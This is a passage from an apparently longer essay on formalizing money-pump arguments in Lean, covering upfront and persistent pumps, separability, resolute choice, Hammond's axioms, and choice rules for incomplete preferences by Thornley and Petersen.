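*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) gives a tree in which he does this. The professor again holds A. The dean first offers A-minus, which amounts to asking for money. If the professor refuses, the dean offers B. If the professor refuses again, the dean offers C. Accepting any offer ends the problem.

The myopic professor refuses to pay when he would get nothing in return. He also refuses B, because he prefers A. He then accepts C, which he prefers to A, and ends up better off by his own preferences.

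The sophisticated professor again starts at the end.

- Third offer: he would take C, because he prefers it to A.
- Second offer: accepting gives him B, and refusing leads to C. He prefers B, so he would accept.
- First offer: accepting gives him A-minus, and refusing leads to B. He prefers A-minus, so he accepts.

He pays the dean at once and keeps the contract he already had. The naive professor refuses the first offer because A-minus isn't an acceptable result, and ends up with B or C.

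| Choice rule | Standard Money Pump | Upfront Money Pump |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | **A-minus** | C |
| Naive | A, C or **A-minus** | B or C |
| Sophisticated | C | **A-minus** |

Lean can check the myopic and sophisticated results just by running the two functions.

The upfront design extends to longer cycles, with one more offer for each extra option, and it can also take more money. Suppose one cent never reverses any of the professor's preferences, however much he has already paid. The dean can then prepare about a hundred million offers, each a cent cheaper than the one before it. The last is C for one cent, the one before that is B for two cents, and the first is A for $1,000,000.02. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz call this the Ruinous Upfront Money Pump. By backward induction, the professor accepts the first offer and pays over a million dollars for the contract he already holds. Running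 through the whole tree in a proof assistant would be impractical, but induction on the number of offers proves the result for every length.

### Choosing the tree after the choice rule

Neither of these trees exploits both the myopic and the sophisticated professor. A theorem that covers both has to say whether the tree may depend on how the agent chooses. For a given relation R that violates X, the two versions are

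`∀ C ∈ Rules, ∃ T ∈ O, ∀ c ∈ C R T, Loss R T c`

and

`∃ T ∈ O, ∀ C ∈ Rules, ∀ c ∈ C R T, Loss R T c`

In the upper formula, the dean learns how the professor chooses before picking a tree. In the lower one, a single tree has to work for every choice rule in `Rules`. If `Rules` contains the myopic and sophisticated rules, the two trees above prove the upper formula for the professor's cycle, but neither proves the lower one.

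An older decision tree, which Rabinowicz found in 1997 by making the exploiter persistent, does prove the lower one. The dean visits three times with the offers of the Standard Money Pump. If the professor accepts an offer, the dean makes the next offer on his next visit. If the professor refuses, the dean repeats the same offer. The myopic professor accepts all three and ends with A-minus, as before. The sophisticated professor reasons as follows.

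- Third visit: whatever he holds, he would accept, because the dean always offers something he prefers.
- Second visit: if he holds C, accepting leads to A-minus and refusing leads to B, so he would accept. If he still holds A, accepting leads to B and refusing leads to C, so he would accept here too.
- First visit: accepting leads to A-minus and refusing leads to B, so he accepts.

Rabinowicz proves that this works for any number of visits and a cycle of any length, provided that the fees never reverse a preference. The professor expects to accept on every later visit, whatever he does now. Accepting now therefore adds one swap to the total, so he ends up one step further round the cycle, with something he prefers to what he would get by refusing.

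The naive professor can still escape from all three trees, so none of them proves either formula if `Rules` includes the naive rule.

Rabinowicz himself doubts that being exploitable makes cyclic preferences irrational. He describes a couple who share their assets. The wife prefers Y to X and X to Z, but her husband prefers Z to Y. If she swaps X for Y, he swaps Y for Z, and she swaps Z for X, they can lose money even though neither has cyclic preferences and both know what is happening. The formula excludes such cases by using a single relation R throughout the tree. If a file used a separate relation for each choice, an agent whose preferences changed could lose money in the same way without ever having cyclic preferences.

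### Trusting yourself after a mistake

Backward induction predicts a choice at every point in the tree, including points that the agent can reach only by making a mistake. If the professor refuses the persistent dean's first offer, which he should accept according to backward induction, then on the second visit he has evidence that he doesn't always choose rationally. It is unclear why he should still be sure that he will choose rationally on the third. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz add that irrational choices might become a bad habit.

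This doubt can stop the pump. Suppose the professor expects that if he accepted the first swap, he would foolishly refuse every later one and end with C. He still expects to end with B if he refuses the first swap. He prefers B to C, so he refuses. His prediction is consistent because accepting the first swap would now be a mistake, and he predicts foolish refusals only after that mistake.

Rabinowicz originally replied that in a short pump, an agent who starts out confident in its own rationality could explain away a few lapses as isolated mistakes. The Upfront Money Pump needs a weaker assumption. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz call a decision problem BI-terminating if every choice that backward induction prescribes ends the problem. In the upfront tree, backward induction always prescribes accepting, and the dean leaves as soon as the professor accepts. The repeated offers are not BI-terminating,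 because accepting the first one leads to a second visit.

For the upfront tree, we need only two assumptions. The first is that the professor is rational at any point he can reach without a mistake. The second is that, at each of those points, he trusts himself to be rational at any later point he can reach without a mistake. The proof is by contradiction.

1. Suppose it is rational to refuse A-minus and then to refuse B. The professor then reaches the offer of C without a mistake, so he would take it, and he can foresee this when the dean offers B. Refusing B therefore leads to C, and he prefers B. So refusing B is a mistake, which contradicts the supposition.
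2. Now suppose it is rational to refuse A-minus. The professor then reaches the offer of B without a mistake. By step 1, refusing B would be a mistake, so he takes it, and he can foresee this when the dean offers A-minus. Refusing A-minus therefore leads to B, and he prefers A-minus. So refusing A-minus is a mistake, which contradicts the supposition.

Refusing A-minus is therefore irrational, and Gustafsson concludes that the professor must accept it. This step could fail if accepting were also irrational. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz answer that we can consistently suppose accepting to be rational. That isn't enough for a Lean proof, which also needs the hypothesis that at least one answer is permissible at every offer the professor reaches without a mistake. Otherwise the set of permitted courses could be empty, and "every course ends in loss" would be vacuously true, as in the section on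 the formula. This assumption seems mild when there are only two answers.

The `sophisticated` function above can't express the weaker assumption, because it computes a rational choice for every branch and so builds in the agent's full trust in itself after a mistake. To formalize the proof by contradiction, we would replace the function with a predicate for permissible answers and state the hypotheses only for points the agent can reach through permissible answers. The theorem would then be stronger, because it would also cover agents who don't trust themselves after a mistake.

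Rabinowicz (2001), in *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*, had already found a BI-terminating tree that works against cyclic preferences. But according to Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, the agent in that tree only misses a sure gain. The tree is therefore enough if Loss includes missed gains, but not if Loss requires the agent to pay for what it could have kept.

An agent can also look ahead by self-regulating, which means avoiding, if it can, any option that may lead to a result it wouldn't have chosen from all those available. In the upfront tree, a self-regulating agent refuses A-minus and so isn't exploited. Gustafsson replies that the proof by contradiction still shows that refusing is irrational. The philosopher Arif Ahmed answers that, irrational or not, the agent keeps its money. Gustafsson considers Ahmed's point irrelevant to whether cyclic preferences are irrational, but it matters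 for the formula, because if C is self-regulation, the upfront tree doesn't end in loss.

Gustafsson's pump with the lottery ticket, from the section on loss, is meant for such agents. Both results the professor can reach are worse than keeping the ticket, so self-regulation gives him no reason to avoid one rather than the other, and he pays the smaller fee.

### What the exploiter may know

Being exploited by someone who knows more than you isn't a sign of irrationality. Rabinowicz therefore requires the agent to know at least as much as the exploiter, including the exploiter's plan. Gustafsson cites a suggestion by Briggs that the exploiter's behaviour only has to match what the agent expects. An exploiter with secret knowledge that he never uses would violate Rabinowicz's condition but not Briggs's. This second version is easier to formalize because the file doesn't have to describe the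 exploiter's mind. We only have to check for a loss in the same tree that the agent uses to choose.

Putting the quantifiers in the wrong order can break this condition by accident. Suppose a woman is 50% confident that a coin landed heads and will buy or sell a $1 ticket on heads for 50 cents. Consider the claim "for every state of the world, there is a bet on which she loses". You can buy the ticket from her if the coin landed heads and sell it to her if it landed tails. The claim is true because the bet may depend on how the coin landed, even though nothing is wrong with her beliefs. A sure loss requires "there is a bet on which she loses in every state".

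The condition that the exploiter may not know more than the agent also needs care. Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, imagine an agent who is looking at a coin that landed heads but hasn't updated her beliefs. It would be odd to forbid the bookie to look at the coin too, so they compare the two parties' evidence instead of their knowledge. They also require the bookie to have the same cognitive limits as the agent, because a bookie who can solve problems too hard for her to compute shouldn't count against her.

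There are two natural ways to encode all this. We can fix a tree that both sides know, which is what the formula does when it gives T to the choice rule. Or we can describe the exploiter by a strategy, such as a function of type

`List Bool → Option (α × α)`

which takes the agent's answers so far and returns the next offer, or nothing if the exploiter leaves. The persistent dean's strategy is to count the acceptances, make the corresponding offer, and leave after three answers. If the agent knows the strategy and the exploiter always leaves after some fixed number of offers, we can unfold the strategy into a tree, so the two encodings give the same theorem. The strategy is more convenient for proofs like Rabinowicz's, which cover any number of visits. If the agent doesn't know the strategy, we are back to a distribution over trees or a tree with missing branches.

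An adaptive exploiter can also learn from the agent's answers, which matters if the agent doesn't fully know its own mind. Zollman and Dorst describe a woman who is 50% confident that a coin will land heads. Tomorrow she will be certain of heads if it landed heads, and still 50% confident of heads if it landed tails. She knows this, but tomorrow she won't be able to tell how confident she is, so she can't infer from her own uncertainty that the coin landed tails.

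Today, the bookie buys ten tickets from her, each paying $1 on heads, for $5 in total. Tomorrow, he offers to sell one back for 99 cents.

- If the coin landed heads, she accepts. He stops there and collects $9 on the other nine tickets, so she loses $4.99.
- If it landed tails, she refuses. He then offers her twenty tickets on heads for $10, which is fair by her odds, and she accepts. The tickets are worthless, so she loses $5.

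The bookie could tell from her refusal that the coin had landed tails. She could have drawn the same conclusion, and would then have turned down the twenty tickets. A file therefore has to specify whether the agent's own answers are part of its information, because if only the bookie can use them, he knows more than she does.

We can avoid the issue by requiring the bookie to fix all his offers in advance, so that they can't depend on her answers. Zollman and Dorst report that the woman is then safe, but they leave open whether this restricts the bookie too much. The requirement rules out the persistent dean, whose offers depend on the professor's answers.

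Cyclic preferences may still be exploitable by fixed offers if we assume more about them. In a pump by Tom Dougherty, which Gustafsson and Rabinowicz discuss, the agent starts with one unit each of A, B and C. The exploiter offers to swap a unit of A for one of C, then a unit of C for one of B, then a unit of B for one of A plus a fee. He makes all three offers regardless of the agent's answers, and the agent always has the unit it needs to trade. The agent prefers to accept each swap, whatever it does about the other two, so it accepts all three and ends with what it started with, less the fee.

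This argument doesn't need backward induction, and it applies to both myopic and sophisticated agents. But it assumes that the options come in interchangeable units, and that the agent's preferences about one more unit don't depend on how many it already has. This is close to the Dutch book argument's premise about adding up prices. It also assumes that accepting one swap doesn't change how the agent will respond to the next. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz object that a choice now might damage the agent's later rationality, which raises the trust problem again in another form.

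## Deciding whether the agent can commit to a plan

The professor who pays the dean up front could have kept contract A by refusing all three offers. He knows this, but also that he would accept B after refusing to pay. A resolute agent could plan to refuse every offer, carry out the plan and keep A for free. Whether a formal agent can be resolute depends on its choice rule, and sometimes only on the rule's type.

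### Separability as an equation

Backward induction assumes separability, which *Money-Pump Arguments* states as a principle about rational moves: whether a move is rational at a choice node doesn't depend on any part of the tree that the agent can't reach from there. Let T be a tree, n a choice node in it, and Tₙ the subtree that starts at n. If C(T, n) is the set of moves the agent may make at n, the principle becomes

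C(T, n) = C(Tₙ, n).

The resolute professor violates this equation. He refuses C at the third offer because he planned to keep A, but he would have taken C if the dean had made only that offer.

In Lean, we can describe a node by the list of answers and chance results that lead to it. The function `rest` then returns what remains of a tree after such a list:

```
def rest {E O : Type} : List Bool → Tree E O → Tree E O
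  | [], t => t
  | b :: p, .choice l r   => rest p (if b then l else r)
  | b :: p, .chance _ l r => rest p (if b then l else r)
  | _ :: _, .done x       => .done x
```

Suppose the choice rule has the type `Tree E O → List Bool → Set Bool`, so that it receives the whole tree and the agent's position in it. Separability is then a condition that a rule may or may not satisfy:

`∀ T p, C T p = C (rest p T) []`

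Suppose instead that the rule has the simpler type `Tree E O → Set Bool` and takes only the remaining tree as input. If two trees differ only in branches the agent has already passed, the rule receives the same input in both, so it must return the same answer. Every rule of this type therefore satisfies separability, which makes it impossible to define a resolute agent in the file. The theorem has no explicit hypothesis about commitment that a reader could reject.

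The `sophisticated` function from the previous section has this defect, if it is one, because it calls itself on the `yes` and `no` branches without passing down the earlier offers. The C in our formula takes a whole tree and returns complete courses through it, so it allows commitment. But the obvious way to program C is by recursion on the tree, which rules out commitment again.

(If the tree has chance nodes, the subtree also needs the record of possible states that our `Tree` type lacks.)

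### The Independence Money Pump in numbers

The effect of commitment is clearest in the pump against agents who violate independence, described in the section on trades. In that pump, a sophisticated agent loses but a resolute agent with the same preferences doesn't.

Someone will draw a number from 1 to 100. A gambler holds a ticket that pays $5 million if the number is 1 to 10 and nothing otherwise. He prefers $1 million for sure to a 10/11 chance of $5 million, but he prefers a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Mixing an 89% chance of nothing into each option in the first pair gives the second pair, so his preferences violate independence.

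An exploiter asks him for $1 to go away. If the gambler refuses, the exploiter waits to hear whether the number is 11 or less. If it is, the ticket has become a 10/11 chance of $5 million, and the exploiter offers $1 million for it. The gambler has three courses:

| Course | 1 to 10 | 11 | 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $1 | $5 million less $1 | loses $1 | loses $1 |
| Refuse to pay, then swap | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
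| Refuse both offers | $5 million | nothing | nothing |

If he is sophisticated, he predicts that he would swap, since he prefers the certain million. Refusing to pay therefore gives him an 11% chance of $1 million. He prefers his ticket minus $1, so he pays. Whatever number comes up, he is exactly $1 poorer than if he had refused both offers.

If he is resolute, he compares the three rows at the start, likes the last one best, and refuses both offers, so he keeps the ticket without paying anything. But if the number is 11, he gets nothing after turning down a million dollars he would have preferred to take.

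A myopic gambler won't pay $1 for nothing, so he refuses the first offer and accepts the second. He ends up with an 11% chance of $1 million, which he likes less than the ticket he started with. This isn't exploitation under Gustafsson's definition, because the new prospect isn't a souring of the old one.

Self-regulation, described in the previous section, doesn't help the gambler either. If he pays, he gets the ticket less $1, and if he refuses, he gets the 11% chance. He would have chosen the free ticket over both, so self-regulation favours neither move, and he pays. A self-regulating agent can't bind itself later, even though it can avoid a bad result early on.

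Gustafsson extends the pump to two other kinds of preference. In one, an agent prefers the certain million to the 10/11 chance of $5 million but is indifferent between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, which also violates independence as stated in the first section. If the million is reduced to $999,999, she still prefers it to the 10/11 chance, but she now prefers the 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $999,999, so the same pump works on her. This step assumes transitivity and that making one prize worse makes a lottery worse.

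The other kind comes from the Allais Paradox, the economist Maurice Allais's objection to independence. Many people prefer $1 million for sure to a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Like the gambler, they prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. They needn't have any preference between $1 million for sure and a 10/11 chance of $5 million, so the pump above may not start.

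Gustafsson adds a coin toss. Suppose a woman with these preferences holds a ticket that gives her the 11% chance of $1 million on heads and the three-prize lottery on tails. If she doesn't pay $1 now, the exploiter will wait for the toss and then offer her, for $2, the lottery she prefers to the one she got. She would accept however the coin landed, which would give her an overall 5% chance of $5 million and a 50% chance of $1 million, less $2. Her original ticket gives her the same chances, so she pays $1 now to avoid paying $2 later. A resolute person would refuse to pay at either point here too.

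### Hammond's derivation of independence

The pump shows that agents who violate independence lose if they satisfy separability. Peter Hammond had already derived independence from behaviour in decision trees, without any exploiter, in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988). Hammond, in *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, summarizes the approach in three axioms:

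- Behaviour is well defined in every finite tree whose chance branches all have positive probabilities.
- Behaviour at a choice node is the same in the whole tree as in the subtree that starts there.
- In every tree, behaviour leads to what the agent would choose from all the results that the tree makes available, however the tree arranges them.

In one decision tree, the agent chooses between X and Y if an event with probability p occurs, and gets Z otherwise.

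1. If the choice between X and Y were the whole problem, the agent might take X exactly when X ≿ Y.
2. By the second axiom, the same is true when the choice comes after the event.
3. Taking X there produces the lottery "X with probability p, otherwise Z". So behaviour in the tree can produce this lottery exactly when X ≿ Y.
4. By the third axiom, behaviour can produce it exactly when the agent finds it at least as good as "Y with probability p, otherwise Z".

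Steps 3 and 4 together give independence. If p were zero, X and Y would both produce Z, so step 3 would fail. This is one reason to exclude zero probabilities.

The gambler can't satisfy all three axioms. In the tree where the draw comes first, step 2 requires him to take the million, so he gets an 11% chance of $1 million, but step 4 requires a 10% chance of $5 million. A sophisticated gambler gives up the third axiom, because what he gets depends on how the tree arranges his options, while a resolute gambler gives up the second.

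The same axioms rule out the professor's cycle. Suppose he might choose A from all three contracts. Now suppose he is offered B first, and a choice between A and C if he declines. He would then take C, so he can't end up with A, which contradicts the third axiom. Similar trees exclude B and C, so he could not choose any of the three.

Hammond's later papers show how a function's type can encode a hypothesis that was previously stated as an axiom. *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (Hammond 1992) defines a behaviour rule β(T, n), which takes the whole tree and a node, and adds consistency in subtrees as an axiom. *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond 2022) replaces this rule with β(Tₙ, n), which takes only the subtree at that node, so behaviour is, in Hammond's words, "dynamically consistent by construction".

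The 2022 paper, which Hammond regards as an advance on the one from 1988, needs one further condition. At every node, the results of behaviour from there on must be those that the agent would choose from the results still available. He proves that preferences allow this exactly when they are complete and transitive and satisfy independence, along with a counterpart of independence for events that have no given probabilities. (Completeness comes from the definitions, because the agent has to be able to choose something from every pair, as with the egg and the album.)

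The argument depends on the condition holding at every node. Suppose we imposed it only at the start of each tree, on a rule that sees the whole tree. The resolute gambler would satisfy it, since he ends up with the lottery he would have chosen from everything available. Step 2 would then be unsupported, and independence wouldn't follow.

Hammond's reason for the condition is that people can change their minds. Standard decision theory often replaces a series of choices with a single choice of strategy, but he points out that real decisions are rarely irrevocable commitments to a strategy. He also wants the theory to cover agents who discover options that weren't in their original decision tree and may then have good reason to depart from their plan.

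Leonard Savage, who had found that his own preferences in Allais's problem violated independence, gave the example of a man buying a car for $2,134.56. The man is tempted to order it with a radio for $2,228.41, because the difference seems trivial. Then he reflects that if he already had the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio, and realizes his error. Under separability, the gambler must judge the million in the same way, as if he already knew that the number was 11 or less. Savage found this kind of reflection convincing. It makes separability attractive, but it doesn't show that an agent who has reflected and still disagrees is making a mistake.

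### The case for keeping to the plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in a 1990 book. The practical case for it is that the resolute gambler gets the lottery he likes best and pays nothing, while the sophisticated gambler, with the same preferences and offers, ends up $1 poorer whatever happens. If being exploited is a sign of irrationality, it's strange to call the rule that leads to exploitation the rational one.

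Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, argues against separability. If the number is 11 or less, the gambler has already borne an 89% risk of getting nothing. Under separability, he must ignore that risk and judge the remaining choice as if it were a new problem. Machina objects that this assumes, for choices over time, the same separability that someone who violates independence rejects for lotteries, since such a person doesn't value one branch of a gamble separately from the others.

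On Machina's approach, the gambler's later preferences come from his original ones. He preferred a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million, so having borne the risk, he now prefers a 10/11 chance of $5 million to a certain $1 million. He can therefore refuse the swap without acting against any preference. He makes the same moves as McClennen's resolute agent in every tree, so we can't use a theorem about behaviour to tell them apart. They differ only in what they prefer when offered the swap.

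Machina also gives an example that doesn't involve money. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either outright. The coin lands heads, for Abigail, and the mother now prefers to give Abigail the treat, which seems sensible. If she had to ignore the toss because it's over, she would be back where she started and should want to toss again.

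Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness. Abigail getting the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from Abigail getting it because her mother picked her. Once the outcomes include this difference, the mother doesn't need to look back at the tree. This is a good account of the mother, but it doesn't settle the case of the gambler. He could say that getting nothing through bad luck in the first stage is different from getting nothing after turning down a million. To treat him differently from the mother, Gustafsson has to argue that the gambler isn't entitled to care about that difference.

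Hammond thought that most critics of this kind of theory hadn't really understood it, but he named Machina and McClennen as exceptions.

### Six ways to be resolute

Gustafsson argues that resolute choice stops looking plausible once someone spells out how it works. He finds six versions in the literature, and they change different parts of the formula in a formal file.

| Version | What happens when you adopt a plan | What changes in the file |
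|---|---|---|
| Counter-Preferential | you follow it even if you prefer not to | the choice rule |
| Revision | you come to prefer following it | the preference relation, partway through the tree |
| Constraint | you can no longer depart from it | the tree, which loses branches |
| Second-Order | you have a further preference for steadfastness, which wins | a second preference relation |
| Fine-Grained | you care whether you stick to it | the outcomes |
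| Conservative | you follow it unless you prefer to depart | the choice rule, but only where you have no strict preference |

His replies to the Revision and Constraint versions are strong. If the gambler has to adopt different preferences to escape, that seems to count against the original ones. A way to bind yourself is an extra option, so the tree has to include it. Odysseus, for example, could sail past the Sirens tied to the mast or untied, and these are different choices. The original tree doesn't include such an option, so a theorem about that tree doesn't apply to a gambler who has one.

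Gustafsson treats the Second-Order version as part of the Fine-Grained one, because the axioms are about your preferences all things considered, and these already take into account any wish to be steadfast. He argues against the Fine-Grained version on the grounds that having adopted a plan is not in itself a reason to keep to it. Your reasons for adopting it either still apply, in which case you don't need the plan, or no longer do.

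You might instead care about not being money-pumped, and so refuse to pay the first dollar. The section on outcomes described Gustafsson's view that a lost opportunity is a sunk cost, but at the first offer nothing is lost yet. He answers that you can already predict you won't keep the free ticket. Once you refuse to pay, nobody can pump you any more, so your preference against being pumped no longer restrains you and you would accept the later offer. He concludes that you should treat giving up the ticket as a cost that will be sunk. This answer relies on the gambler wanting the million when the time comes, which Machina's gambler doesn't.

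The Conservative version doesn't help the gambler, because he strictly prefers the million to his ticket. It matters for agents with preferential gaps, who often don't strictly prefer to depart from a plan.

That leaves the Counter-Preferential version, which people usually have in mind. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to choose against your own preference at the moment of choice if that preference already reflects everything you care about. David Gauthier had offered a practical reason to do so, which is that following the plan is better than what you would have got if you had never adopted it. Gustafsson replies that this is the wrong comparison at the later node, because the gambler's alternative to keeping the ticket is now a certain million, not the position of someone without a plan.

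Gustafsson is right about what the alternatives are at that node. But to conclude that only those alternatives matter, he needs the principle that your current preference among them settles what is rational, which is very close to separability. The informal note *On Money-Pump Arguments* makes this complaint about his replies on foresight and on resoluteness. It rejects separability outright, on the view that you sometimes do better by choosing on behalf of your counterparts in other branches as well as yourself. Gustafsson's premise may still be true, and many people find it obvious, but he gives those who don't share it no independent reason to accept it.

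### Making commitment a parameter

A neutral formal statement would take neither side in its types. It would give the choice rule the whole tree and add an explicit parameter for whether the agent can commit. With `unbound`, the agent predicts its later choices by backward induction. With `bound`, it compares complete courses at the start, takes one whose result it doesn't strictly disprefer to any other available result, and follows it to the end. Let K contain the complete and transitive preferences over lotteries that also satisfy Gustafsson's premises about small sourings, and let Loss be exploitation as he defines it. Two theorems then hold:

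`∀ R ∈ K, ¬ Indep R → ∃ T ∈ O, ∀ c ∈ C unbound R T, Loss R T c`

`∀ R ∈ K, ∀ T ∈ O, ∀ c ∈ C bound R T, ¬ Loss R T c`

The Independence Money Pump proves the upper formula. If an agent has complete preferences and violates independence, its preference either reverses, like the gambler's, or turns into indifference, like the woman's. The same decision tree can exploit both kinds of agent.

The lower formula has a short proof. Suppose a bound agent ends with X-minus although it could have had X by refusing every offer, and it prefers X to X-minus. Then it chose one course when another available course had a result it strictly preferred, which the `bound` rule forbids. The proof doesn't use independence. The file should also include a proof that the rule always permits at least one course, so that the theorem isn't vacuous. The rule does so in a finite tree, because there are finitely many courses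 and transitive preferences have no cycles.

The two theorems are consistent with each other, and the dispute is over whether a money-pump argument can use both backward induction and a test that compares whole plans. Johanna Thoma argued in 2020 that arguments combining the two fail. Backward induction makes sense if you aim at each moment to get what you most prefer then, whereas comparing whole plans makes sense if you aim to do well by your preferences over the options you had at the start. Gustafsson replies that we can hold agents to both standards, since they never conflict for anyone who maximizes expected utility, and that the gambler is irrational because he is forced to violate one of them.

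This answer works only for readers who already accept both standards. A resolute gambler rejects the first standard and accepts the second, and the lower theorem describes him accurately. His opponents have to argue that he can't or shouldn't follow the `bound` rule, and the file doesn't contain that argument.

The parameter can also be the price of commitment. Suppose a lawyer will hold the gambler to his plan for 40 cents, and we add this option to the tree. An otherwise sophisticated gambler pays the lawyer, since 40 cents is less than the dollar he would lose to the exploiter. If the lawyer charges $2, he pays the exploiter instead. Either way he ends up with a souring of the ticket he would have had by refusing every offer, and he avoids the loss only if commitment is free.

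## Applying the definitions to an agent with incomplete preferences

The section on the formula introduced the Single-Souring Money Pump, which the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested in 1997. Suppose a woman faces it and knows the whole decision tree before she starts. She can keep her apple (A) or give it up for a choice between an orange (B) and A-minus, the apple less one cent. She can't compare the orange with A or A-minus.

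Only A-minus is a loss. Whether the pump works depends on the agent's choice rule and on whether the formula uses "every course" or "some course".

| Choice rule | What it forbids | Possible results | Every course a loss? | Some course a loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetful | anything strictly worse than something she can still get | A, B or A-minus | no | yes |
| Remembering | that, and anything strictly worse than something she turned down | A or B | no | no |

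If only forcing pumps count, she is safe under both rules. If permitting pumps also count, she is exploitable when she forgets the apple and safe when she remembers it.

Of the two rules, only the forgetful one satisfies separability. Once the agent has given up the apple, the remembering rule makes her take the orange, although it would let her take either the orange or A-minus if that choice were the whole tree. So if a file's types give the choice rule only the remaining tree as input, those types alone make her exploitable.

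### Thornley's policy

Elliott Thornley proposes the remembering rule as a policy, under which an agent that has turned down X never later chooses anything it strictly disprefers to X. He claims that the policy protects an agent from every money pump for completeness and never requires the agent to act against its preferences. The resolute gambler in the previous section, by contrast, does act against his preferences when he turns down a million dollars that he would rather have.

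Thornley's proof assumes that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows in advance what trades it will face, and can predict its own later choices by backward induction.

Suppose the agent turns down A and moves on to a choice between B and C. The policy can make it act against a preference only if it prefers B to C but has to take C because it prefers A to B. By transitivity, it also prefers A to C, so both remaining options are worse than A. An agent that could foresee this would have taken A, so it would never face this situation.

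The same idea works for any finite number of results. Let S be the set of results that the agent can still reach and that are not strictly worse than anything it turned down. Foresight ensures that S isn't empty. Pick an x in S such that the agent prefers nothing else in S to x. If the agent preferred some reachable z outside S to x, it must have turned down some w that it prefers to z. It would then also prefer w to x, so x couldn't be in S. Choosing x therefore obeys the policy and doesn't go against any preference.

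If the agent lacks foresight, S can be empty. Thornley replies that we can then blame the loss on the agent's ignorance or poor reasoning, not its preferences.

Someone who accepts separability can object that the apple is gone and so shouldn't affect the woman's choice between an orange and A-minus. But she has to pick one, and her preferences don't determine which. A habit of picking the orange is no worse by her own preferences and saves her a cent.

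The policy needs a careful definition of "turned down". Suppose she first picks one of two boxes and then takes one item from it. The first box holds an apple and a pear, and the second holds an orange and A-minus. If she picks the second box, nobody has offered her the apple by itself, so a definition that counts only direct offers would let her take A-minus. The definition therefore has to count as turned down everything she could have reached by a different move.

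The policy also depends only on what she has already turned down. Suppose someone first offers her A-minus and, if she refuses, lets her choose between the apple and the orange. She hasn't turned anything down yet, so the policy alone doesn't stop her from paying the cent. She might reason that if she refuses, she could end up with the orange, which she doesn't prefer to A-minus. To rule out paying, she has to compare A-minus with the plan of refusing and then choosing the apple.

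### Petersen's choice rule

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* gives a rule that compares whole plans. It builds on strong maximality, which Bradley (2015) proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* as a rule for single choices. Under strong maximality, the agent eliminates every option that it strictly disprefers to another. It then eliminates any option that it finds exactly as good as an eliminated one, and continues until it can eliminate no more.

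For example, suppose a man prefers a peach to a plum, is indifferent between the plum and a fig, and can't compare the fig with the peach. The ordinary Maximization Rule permits the peach and the fig. Strong maximality permits only the peach, because the fig is no better than the plum. (If his preferences were transitive, he would prefer the peach to the fig, and the two rules would agree.)

Bradley shows that strong maximality always leaves at least one option to choose exactly when preferences are Suzumura consistent, meaning that no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict preference. A file that uses this rule for such agents therefore avoids the empty choice sets that made "every course ends in loss" vacuously true in the section on the formula.

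Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, permits a plan at a node if it meets two conditions:

- It is strongly maximal among the plans available at that node.
- No other such plan was more choiceworthy earlier.

In a tree without chance nodes, this becomes quite short, because Petersen proves that a plan is permissible later exactly when it was permissible at the start. In Lean, with `Strict` as defined in the section on trades, we can write:

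```
inductive Out {α : Type} (R : α → α → Prop) (S : Set α) : α → Prop
  | worse {x y : α} : x ∈ S → y ∈ S → Strict R y x → Out R S x
  | tied {x y : α} : x ∈ S → Out R S y → R x y → R y x → Out R S x

def Dsm {α : Type} (R : α → α → Prop) (start now : Set α) : Set α :=
  {x | x ∈ now ∧ ¬ Out R start x}
```

Here `start` is the set of results the agent could reach at the beginning, and `now` is the set it can still reach. The woman eliminates A-minus at the start, because she prefers the apple to it. After she gives up the apple, `now` contains the orange and A-minus, and `Dsm` returns only the orange. She also refuses to pay the cent in the tree where someone offers her A-minus first.

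The argument `start` is the agent's memory. If you delete it and use `now` in its place, you get a separable rule, and the pump works again. `Dsm` can return an empty set at a point that the agent reaches only by mistake, so a theorem about agents who make mistakes needs a fallback for that case.

### What the six propositions cover

Petersen's first six propositions combine different ways of choosing with different amounts of uncertainty.

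| Proposition | How the agent chooses | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | myopically, with strong maximality | certainty | no forcing pump works |
| 2 | naively, with Dynamic Strong Maximality | certainty | the agent can end with any strongly maximal result and with nothing else |
| 3 | naively, with Dynamic Strong Maximality | chance events whose probabilities don't depend on later choices | a plan is permissible later exactly when it was permissible earlier |
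| 4 | by backward induction, with strong maximality | no guarantee even under certainty | the agent may miss a sure gain or accept a sure loss |
| 5 | by backward induction, with Dynamic Strong Maximality | certainty | the agent ends with a strongly maximal result |
| 6 | by backward induction, with Dynamic Strong Maximality | chance events of any kind | a plan is permissible later exactly when it was permissible earlier |

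Backward induction can't handle preferential gaps without modification, because an agent can't predict its later choice between two options that it doesn't rank. Petersen uses a "splitting" procedure from Rabinowicz, in which the agent solves the decision tree once for each choice it might make at such a point and then picks its favourite solution.

Splitting is enough in the woman's case. She considers the tree in which she would take A-minus and the tree in which she would take the orange, and rejects any solution that leaves her with A-minus.

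By Proposition 4, splitting isn't enough in general. Suppose the man with the peach, plum and fig can take the fig now or choose later between the peach and the plum. He knows he would later take the peach, so he compares the fig with the peach, can't rank them, and may take the fig. If he had compared all three fruits together, strong maximality would have ruled out the fig. Backward induction leaves the plum out of the comparison because he would never choose it. Dynamic Strong Maximality puts it back in.

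Propositions 3 and 6 also assume that the agent values a plan by averaging over chance outcomes, and that its preferences between plans don't change over time. Proposition 6 even covers a game in which someone predicts the agent's later choice and sets the earlier odds accordingly.

### Gaps between gambles

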